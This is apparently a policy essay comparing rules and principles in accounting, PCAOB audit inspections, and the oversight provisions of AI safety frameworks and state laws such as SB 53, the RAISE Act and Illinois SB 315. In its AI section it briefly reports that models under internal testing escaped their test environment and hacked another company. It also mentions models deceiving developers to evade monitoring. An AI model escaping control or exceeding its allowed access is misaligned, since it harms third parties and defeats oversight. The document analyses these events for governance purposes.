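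The evidence on what real companies did is also mixed. Lim and Cheng cite a study of large companies' leases from 2007 to 2009, in which companies using American rules kept leases off the balance sheet more often than comparable companies using IFRS. But *The standard-setters' toolkit*, a study of leases in Australia, Britain and Canada, found that leaving out the numerical thresholds did not materially increase the number of leases that companies treated as debt. Lim and Cheng found conflicting results in research outside leasing too.

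### When nobody asks

None of these experiments removed the people who might ask questions. An American finance chief who imagines being questioned by the SEC knows that the SEC could really ask, as could shareholders' lawyers and an auditor that could itself be held liable.

To apply the condition for compliance, suppose, using invented figures, that putting a lease on the balance sheet would cost the managers $5 million in lost bonuses, that the penalty for a breach is $100 million, and that nothing else is at stake. Under a precise rule, the managers can pay $1 million to redraft the lease so that it falls outside the threshold. An inspector would then have no breach to charge them with, so the chance of a finding against them, *q*, is zero, and more inspections or heavier fines would not change their decision.

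Under a vague standard, redrafting can't make them safe. At the odds used in the earlier table, the expected penalty is $15 million with regular inspection, so they report the debt. With almost no inspection, the expected penalty falls to $0.6 million, so they hide the debt and save the $1 million they would have spent on redrafting. The vague standard therefore restrains them better than the rule when inspection is likely, but is cheaper to game when inspection is unlikely.

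Vagueness can make a lawsuit more likely but less likely to succeed. Lim and Cheng cite an analysis of American shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2005, which found that plaintiffs were more likely to cite the principles-based parts of the accounting standards. A company that breaks a complicated rule can more easily claim it made an innocent mistake. But in a mock-jury experiment by Kadous and Mercer, most juries found against an auditor who had allowed aggressive accounting that broke a precise standard, and most found for the auditor when the standard was imprecise. *Principles-Based Accounting Standards and Regulatory Enforcement* describes practitioners who see rules as protection from enforcement, and regulators who say that principles protect companies and auditors better because they emphasise substance.

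Some of the experiments in Nelson's review come closer to a setting where no one second-guesses the auditor. Auditors were more likely to accept a client's aggressive accounting when they had no authoritative guidance and the client's audit committee was weak. When earlier cases conflicted, they tended to let the client choose. But they read the same vague phrase, "reasonable estimate", more conservatively when the client exposed them to a higher risk of lawsuits.

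Nelson concludes that regulators who want accurate or cautious accounts should combine vigorous enforcement with standards too imprecise to offer a safe harbour. People who favour principles often quote the advice about imprecise standards. But the research he reviews gives little reason to expect restraint without vigorous enforcement, except from people who care about the substance for its own sake.

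Theorists have reached similar conclusions. Using a mathematical model, Schantl and Wagenhofer find in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2021) that principles give investors more relevant information but are harder to enforce, so the better choice depends on the size of the penalties. Gao, Sapra and Xue instead model the quality of the evidence about a transaction. According to Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*, they favour principles when there is enough evidence, and rules when the evidence is weak and managers could exploit it.

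That is a good argument for precise rules where nobody reliable is checking, provided there is something definite to measure. Nelson notes that leases suit numerical thresholds because the contract fixes the payments and the asset is physical and has a lifespan. The likely cost of a lawsuit has no such fixed quantities, so its standard has to rely on words like "probable", which experienced auditors interpret differently. Replacing the word with a percentage might not help much, because people also struggle to estimate the percentage.

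## What happened to audits where inspectors could not look?

Auditors must themselves meet a vague standard. Before they sign an opinion on a company's accounts, they must gather enough evidence to support it, and how much is enough depends on the company. Investors see only the opinion, which normally reads the same whether the auditor counted the stock in the warehouse or took the manager's word for it.

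Economists call a service a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after they receive it. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) applies the term to audits as outside investors experience them. A careless audit does no visible harm if the accounts are right. If they are wrong, investors may find out years later, when they can only sue the auditor or stop trusting it. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) notes that investors often rely on an audit because the auditor can be punished in these ways afterward. The company that hires the auditor sees more of the work, but it may not want a demanding auditor.

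Researchers have tried to estimate audit quality from public information, such as how often an auditor warns that a client may go out of business. Aobdia compared these measures with the deficiencies that American inspectors had found in individual audits. Several measures predicted deficiencies, but even together they predicted them poorly, so someone has to read an auditor's files to find out how well it did its work.

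### When audit firms reviewed one another

Until 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another's files under a system called peer review, which the profession paid for. The reviewing firm gave an opinion that could be clean, modified or adverse. Even the largest firms were reviewed only once every three years. Critics said the reviewers were not independent and enforcement was weak.

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, tested whether companies that hire auditors responded to the opinions. Audit firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. This suggests that reviewers could tell better audit firms from worse ones, although even the better firms may have been doing too little. The opinions were more informative than membership in Responsible Care, which revealed little about the companies that joined.

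*Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech on the PCAOB's website, describes a government policy that began as fairly hands-off and became negotiated oversight of self-regulation. In May 2002, GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report to a member of Congress, was still following up on recommendations to strengthen the profession's system of self-regulation. Later that year, after Enron and other scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and required it to inspect the auditors of companies registered with the SEC.

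Gipper and colleagues explain why the profession might not have fixed the problem itself. Auditors probably know how to improve their audits, but the improvements cost money and clients may not be willing to pay for them. A firm that skimps on its audits also bears only part of the damage when investors lose faith in auditors generally. A public inspector can force firms to make the improvements. But it can also run short of money, give in to political pressure or grow too close to the firms it oversees, so replacing peer review was not certain to help.

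### How an inspection works

The PCAOB is a quasi-public body supervised by the SEC and funded mostly by listed companies. It inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 SEC-registered clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer.

Inspectors tell the firm when they plan to come and ask for a list of its audits of SEC-registered companies and the people who worked on them. They choose which audits to examine using a system that gives more weight to risky ones. For each audit, they read the working papers, where the auditor recorded what it did, and meet the team. They check whether the auditor followed the required procedures, how it dealt with any errors it found in the accounts, and whether it was independent of the client. At the four largest firms (the Big Four), this fieldwork typically takes five to seven months.

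Inspectors also look at how the partners run the firm, including how it pays and disciplines them and how it decides whether to take on a risky client.

The firm can answer each criticism of an audit. If the PCAOB is not satisfied with the answer, it describes the deficiency in the first part of a public report, without naming the client. The deficiency is typically that the auditor did not gather enough evidence. The firm must then do the missing work and correct its approach in future audits. Criticisms of the firm's own quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them. All of the Big Four received criticisms of this kind after their first inspections, in 2003.

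The PCAOB can also fine firms and individual auditors, and revoke the registration a firm needs to audit SEC-registered companies. In November 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported the largest mass revocation in the PCAOB's history. But most deficiencies lead to published criticism and more work rather than a fine.

### Did investors notice?

If inspections make accounts more believable, share prices should react more strongly when a company reports an unexpected profit or loss. In simplified form, Gipper and colleagues estimated

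*R* = *a* + *b* × *S* + controls

Here *R* is the abnormal return on a company's shares over the three days around its announcement. *S* is the surprise, the gap between the reported profit per share and analysts' median forecast. *b* measures how strongly investors respond to the surprise.

The PCAOB phased in its inspections, which gave the study comparison groups. It carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and began full inspections of the large firms in 2004, but took three years to inspect all the small American firms. The study compared American clients of the large firms with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. It compared clients of the small firms with other American companies whose auditors were still waiting for their first inspection.

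For clients of the large firms, *b* rose by almost 20% relative to the comparison group. Good news that would previously have raised a company's shares by 2% would now raise them by about 2.4%. *b* also rose significantly for clients of the small firms. In both groups, the increase was concentrated among profitable companies.

Sarbanes-Oxley made many other changes at the same time, and investors might have reacted to those instead. One was a new requirement on internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent error and fraud, but the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from that requirement. The effect also wasn't concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, although those companies had the most reason to reassure investors on their own initiative.

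The study can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the penalties and audit standards that came with them, and it does not weigh the benefits against the costs. It also measures what investors believed, which can be wrong, as it was about Wirecard's accounts. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an economic adviser to it, although the PCAOB did not fund the work.

### The countries that refused

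A foreign company that raises money on American markets must file audited accounts with the SEC, so its auditor falls under the PCAOB wherever it is based. The PCAOB began inspecting foreign auditors in 2005, but some governments would not let it in. According to *Blind Spots*, a 2013 conference paper, those governments cited sovereign control.

Their refusal let researchers compare foreign companies that all had to register with the SEC but whose auditors faced different chances of inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used three measures of an auditor's work:

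- how often it issued a "going concern" opinion, which warns that a client may not survive;
- how often it reported a material weakness, meaning a serious fault in the client's internal controls;
- how much the client managed its earnings.

Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings and reported more weaknesses than auditors it could not inspect, and their clients managed their earnings less. Before the inspection regime began, the two groups had shown no observable difference. The inspectable auditors did better both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

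What Lamoreaux compares is access, rather than whether an inspector had actually come. *Blind Spots* treats access as akin to the threat of inspection.

Governments that refused may have differed from the others in ways that affected audits later. The similarity before inspections began makes this less likely but can't rule out other changes that came afterwards. The going-concern measure is also hard to interpret, because Aobdia found that audits with going-concern opinions had more deficiencies, not fewer. Aobdia interpreted this as a "disclaimer effect", in which an auditor may issue the warning to protect itself instead of doing more work. The evidence on material weaknesses and earnings management does not depend on how one interprets the warnings.

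*Audit Regulation and Cost of Equity Capital* (2020) found that companies could raise equity more cheaply if their auditors came from countries that allowed PCAOB inspections than if they came from countries that prohibited them. The benefit was smaller for well-governed companies, whose investors presumably had less need of an outside inspector. Analysts' forecasts were also better where inspectors had access. The study relied on the fact that governments began allowing inspections at different times, so a single worldwide event is unlikely to explain the result.

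China and Hong Kong were among the places that kept inspectors out. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in 2020, and the PCAOB gained access to both in 2022.

### Companies that never dealt with the PCAOB

Inspections can also affect companies that have no dealings with American regulators. A Japanese audit firm might have one client listed in New York and many listed only in Tokyo. PCAOB inspectors will examine only the New York client's audit, but the firm may then change how it audits all its clients.

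Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied 55 countries and found that a foreign auditor's first inspection improved its audits of clients not listed in the United States. The improvement went beyond the effect of the threat of inspection, so the visit itself seems to help.

Shroff asked whether companies outside the SEC's rules gained anything when the PCAOB inspected their auditors. He compared them with similar companies in the same country whose auditors had no SEC-registered clients, so that a new law or a recession there would affect both groups. He included only companies that kept the same auditor before and after the inspection, so that switches to better auditors would not distort the result.

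The published version of *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) estimates that after their auditor received a report free of deficiencies, companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that would be $14 million of new capital and $5 million of investment. The effects were larger for companies that had trouble raising money and for those in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

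The effect on financing was also stronger in countries with little corruption and a strong rule of law. The PCAOB seems to have made up for missing audit inspectors more easily than for weak courts, since a lender who trusts a company's accounts still needs a way to get the money back.

Shroff's 2015 draft separated the effect of better accounts from the effect of greater trust in them. In his sample, the PCAOB published its reports on foreign auditors an average of 863 days after it finished the inspection. The auditors' clients produced better accounts soon after the inspection, but they did not borrow or invest significantly more until the report came out. Their long-term debt then rose from about 8% of assets to 8.9%, and their annual investment from 4.6% to 5.1%. Shroff warned that American companies would probably not see effects as large, because the companies in his sample started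 with little debt and came from countries with weaker regulation.

If that is right, the companies gained nothing from more accurate accounts until investors had a reason to believe them. The chemical firm with the safety score of 90 had the same problem when nobody could check the scores. Investors may also have needed more time to notice the improvement, as Shroff noted, although earlier research had found effects within a year.

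Aobdia and Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share*, found that inspected foreign auditors also benefited, taking 4% to 6% of the market from competitors after the PCAOB published its reports. Auditors in countries that refused access could not gain market share this way, however good their work was.

### Gaming the sample

Inspectors read only a small share of a firm's audits and judge the firm by those. This works only if the firm does not learn too early which audits they will pick. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and the firm paid a penalty in 2019.

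Some invented figures show why such a list is valuable. Suppose a firm carries out 500 audits a year, the PCAOB will inspect 25 of them, and bringing an audit up to standard costs $200,000. To be sure of a clean report, the firm would have to spend $100 million without the list but only $5 million with it. The chance of inspection for each of the other 475 audits would fall from 5% to zero, and the inspectors would publish a low deficiency rate that was true only of the audits they had read.

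Auditors at several firms have also cheated in their training exams. An inspector checking a firm's quality controls could see that everyone had passed the course, but not whether they had learned anything. CMA Australia's *KPMG Caught Out by US Watchdog*, an angry opinion piece, asks why the fine on KPMG's Australian auditors came from an American watchdog, and what Australia's own regulators were doing.

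More precise audit standards would not have prevented either kind of cheating. KPMG's staff found out which work the inspectors would check, and the people who cheated on exams faked evidence that they knew the standards.

### Paperwork or judgement?

Inspectors judge an audit after it is over, largely from the files. An auditor who thought hard about a difficult estimate but wrote little down may look more careless than one who judged it poorly and wrote a long memo. Critics of the PCAOB have therefore long complained that inspections produce more documentation without better audits. Gipper and colleagues quote a 2009 article in which Glover, Prawitt and Taylor called the inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional".

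Some of the best evidence for this view comes from researchers who think inspections work. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox report that inspectors found gaps in the auditors' work, but that none of the deficiencies in the sample indicated that the auditor had missed an existing material weakness. The PCAOB also does not choose audits at random, so the deficiencies it finds may not represent a firm's usual work.

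An auditor who never checks whether a client's cash exists will usually be right, since most companies' cash does exist, but skipping the check can be a serious failure even in a year when nothing was wrong. According to Gipper and colleagues, DeFond and Lennox found in a large sample that inspections improved audits of internal controls. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) reports that, among small and midsize firms, more frequent inspection led auditors to make more rigorous and better-informed decisions. It adds that the difference in inspection frequency may have created two tiers of audit quality and fees.

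*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reviews the research on both systems. According to a summary on LSE's blog site, almost half of the small audit firms in the United States left the market as a direct result of PCAOB inspections. Their departure may not have hurt investors if they were the worst auditors, but it left companies with fewer firms to choose from.

The same summary says that investors and audit committees did not seem to find either peer review reports or PCAOB reports helpful. But the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* lists inspection reports among the things they consider when they evaluate an auditor. The chairs may have been more polite because they were talking to the PCAOB's own staff. Even so, the market share that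 inspected foreign auditors gained is hard to explain if nobody used the reports.

On balance, inspections seem to have improved audits as well as adding paperwork. Paperwork alone does not explain why so many results point the same way, including the reduced earnings management in countries that let the inspectors in. The critics are right that a deficiency rate, like Responsible Care's certificates, is mainly evidence about process. The PCAOB has not settled on the right measure. In 2026, board member George Botic was still asking whether a formal definition of audit quality could serve as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

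### The PCAOB in late 2026

The SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million for the year, 9.4% less than in 2025. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee that provides most of the money "functions as a tax" on public companies and broker-dealers. The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, supports reassessing how it inspects. The PCAOB has also delayed a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, and Logothetis wants to ask the public which of its requirements are unnecessary.

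Punishment of auditors had already become rarer. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the PCAOB and the SEC in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Monetary sanctions fell by 66% to $17.9 million. The PCAOB brought nearly all of the cases, and it imposed 98% of its 2025 penalties before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned on 22 July. Foreign firms and individuals accounted for 93% of the total sanctions.

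The PCAOB's latest inspection results look much better than the previous year's. In 2025, its inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the rates of deficiencies serious enough to appear in the first part of the inspection reports.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
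| US Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The rate would fall if auditors did better work, but also if inspectors became more lenient or chose easier audits to examine. The increase at foreign firms in global networks is slight evidence against greater leniency, which should have lowered the rate there as well. Logothetis said the PCAOB was still working to identify what had caused the results.

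## What do AI safety standards ask for, and who can check the answer?

When a PCAOB inspector doubts an audit, she can read the auditor's files and compare them with a published audit standard. An outsider who doubts an AI developer's safety claims usually has no right to see the developer's files, and the developer wrote the standard they would be compared with. Since 2023, governments have collected promises from developers and passed a few laws. Some of these promises and laws change the outsider's position much more than others.

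### Inside a safety framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is fairly typical of safety frameworks. It covers three categories of risk, with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases such a model. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development as well.

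Suppose OpenAI gives 80 novices a planning exercise and lets half of them use the model. Of the 40 who use it, 13 succeed, compared with 9 of the 40 who don't. The framework sets no threshold for whether four extra successes are "meaningful". If staff decide they are, they must then decide whether a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests minimises the risk "sufficiently". These figures are invented, but the framework does require these judgements. Under it, a group of OpenAI's own staff made recommendations and its leadership decided. An outsider with all the data could disagree with the decision without being able to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

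One clause also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and still protected the public better than the rival did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after its models hacked another company.

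Developers have some good reasons to keep this discretion. A number chosen in 2025 might be far too strict or too lax for a model built in 2026. Some promises in a framework are definite enough to check, such as a promise to run a certain test before release, but those that matter most for safety tend to depend on words like "sufficiently".

Governments have adopted much the same structure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares six American state bills, two international instruments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The open-ended words recur too. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated", and the test in the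 European Union's code of practice is whether risks are "acceptable".

### Who writes, who looks and who punishes

The main instruments differ most in what they let outsiders do. The table describes the version of SB 813, a California bill, that its sponsor introduced in 2025.

| Instrument | Who writes the standard | Who can see unpublished evidence | Who can test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
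| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies and the White House, in general terms | Nobody by right | The developer, and outsiders it invites | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The developer, within an agreed outline | Nobody by right | The developer, and outsiders it invites | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU sets the duties; the developer writes the framework | The European Commission | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
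| California's SB 53 | The developer | A state office receives summaries and incident reports | No body has the task | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer, subject to any state rules | A new state office receives reports | The office assesses developers | Up to $1m, or $3m for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | The developer | State bodies receive summaries and incident reports; auditors gain access from 2028 | Auditors, for compliance | Civil penalties |
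| California's SB 813, as introduced | Private bodies approved by the state | The private body | The private body | Loss of certification and of a legal defence |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies and the White House | The company's outside auditor | The outside auditor | None |

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to publish reports on what the models could do. Other companies joined later. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a broken promise might have had legal consequences, but only if somebody had evidence of it.

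The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Signatories agreed to publish frameworks with risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its model's risks were below them. CSIS counts 20 signatories and classes the commitments among the lightest it studied. It adds that a company may prefer flexible commitments because they suit its products and internal organisation, rather than because it wants to do as little as possible.

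In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The US government tests some models by agreement. CSIS reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arranged to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for this kind of access. Federal testers may therefore learn more than any other outsider, but these arrangements don't let them stop a release.

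### What the European Commission can do

The EU published its code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time, but the AI Act's duties on developers of the most capable models apply whether or not they sign. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, the developer writes a framework that defines which risks it will accept and with what margin of safety. Before releasing a model, the developer decides whether the risks meet its criteria, and it sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a confidential report. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

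Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer. Formally, it can therefore interpret the standard, test compliance and punish breaches. For a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A fine of that size makes *F* in the condition for compliance large enough to matter even if the chance of examination is modest.

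The chance that an examination ends in a finding of breach, *q*, is harder to judge. The Commission can read the report a developer based its decision on and ask why the developer thought the risk acceptable. But if experts disagree about whether a test measures the risk, access to the report won't resolve their disagreement. The EU's rules also cover more kinds of harm than the American laws. CSIS mentions large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which are harder to quantify than deaths or property damage.

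### A close reading of SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

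Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for spotting dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. SB 53 sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by describing an approach that seldom uses them.

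The law is much more exact about the harm it is meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The developer still has to judge how likely such harm is and what likelihood to tolerate.

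SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care". That is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court could have decided what it meant in a particular case. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its statement of legislative intent. Its binding duty is to follow the developer's own framework, so a court would start from that text.

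The state can now take a developer to court for ignoring its own framework, whereas before 2026 the developer mainly risked embarrassment. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The IASC had no such power over companies that falsely claimed to follow its standards. However, the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an executive can easily believe in good faith that safeguards are "sufficient".

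The duty to comply also rewards developers for promising little. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will spend three weeks testing every new model, and another promises "appropriate" outside testing. Both then release a model after only two days of tests. The first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can reasonably argue that it hasn't, so the first has a reason to copy the second's wording next year. The state could argue that a nearly empty framework does not describe an approach at all, but there is little in the law to support that argument because it does not set a level of detail.

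A developer can also change its framework easily. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the justification, and no clause stops a developer from weakening a promise shortly before the promise would apply. Customers and journalists can at least see the change, as shareholders can when a company departs from a governance code.

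### What California can find out

SB 53 relies on what developers and their employees report. It does not direct any agency to test models or routinely inspect developers' records.

A large developer that releases a model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who already has a suspicion would therefore find the original documents. For models used internally, the developer sends confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

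The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

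In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin, citing Politico, reports that the disclosure and enforcement rules in California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that bypasses another company's security and exposes its confidential information. OpenAI had once opposed the law, so the request is some evidence that fear of a scandal can change what a company wants from its regulator.

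Employees may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. An employee usually can't prove that a risk is unacceptable, but she may well know that a promised test never took place. Late amendments removed contractors from these protections, according to an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly.

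### A million dollars per violation

Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of the framework, a false statement or a missing report. Others who think a developer has ignored its framework can complain to the attorney general, and employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own suits. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to the same California State Assembly analysis.

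For any company large enough to face the framework duty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the developer in the example saves $3 million by cutting its outside testing short, a single penalty would leave the shortcut profitable even if detection were certain. Several penalties might make it unprofitable, but the statute does not specify whether skipping a test for three models is one violation or three. *F* is therefore small in the condition for compliance, and most of the law's effect has to come through *r*. A court case would publicise the breach, and customers, investors or legislators might react. That could be a serious threat to a company that depends on public trust, but only if somebody finds the breach.

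### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's. Like California's law, the text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to write, implement, comply with and publish its framework, so developers will have to supply much of the missing detail.

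Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The main difference is oversight, which New York's act gives to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, and Government Technology reported that the office would assess large developers and publish a report every year. The department could correct one of SB 53's main weaknesses by specifying in its rules how detailed a framework must be. Nobody yet knows whether it will, because the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

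New York's penalties are no more likely to deter developers than California's. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest", at $1 million for a first violation. But developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois has gone further on testing with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements on auditors' access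 to evidence and on publishing the results.

Illinois SB 315 will require someone other than the developer to examine whether the developer follows its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws that rely on documents developers create and compliance they report themselves. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

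Auditors will ask whether the developer followed its stated protocols, not whether the protocols are adequate. If the developer promised three weeks of outside testing, an auditor can check the dates and invoices. If it promised "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to accept the developer's view of what is appropriate or form its own. Independent certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much the same limit.

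Legislators elsewhere have been reluctant to require outside checks. CSIS reports that a requirement to use outside evaluators was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped from the final text. In New York, the same idea met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed act. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 would require outside evaluations, while a Massachusetts bill would leave them optional.

Two other California bills were about the people who would do the checking. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to write safety standards and certify AI models against them. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, in its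 2025 version, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct, but it did not define what a safe developer has to do.

### The case for "trust but verify"

There is a serious argument for California's "trust but verify" approach. The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, develops the idea into a guide to implementing SB 53.

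The Carnegie report begins with an "evidence dilemma". If legislators write detailed rules now, they may lock in bad ones, because AI changes quickly and nobody yet knows which safety practices work, but if they wait for evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because developers have much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own practices, but it requires them to publish what they do and report what goes wrong. Legislators can later compare the published practices and turn the ones that work into firmer requirements.

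This answers part of the objection to vague standards. If the aim in the first few years is to learn, five developers with five different thresholds are more useful than five that follow the same untested rule. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about all three state laws, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Mandating transparency was also politically possible. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

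The "verify" half is weaker. *Trust but Verify* says the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. SB 53 gives the state incident reports, protected witnesses and a power to sue, but no inspectors and no regular access to evidence. The Carnegie paper recognises some of this. It calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

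Their argument from evidence also depends on what developers publish. A legislator learns little about which practices work from a framework full of words like "appropriate", and a developer that reports only summaries chooses what goes into them. The writers know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it. One has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

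### When the provider defines compliance

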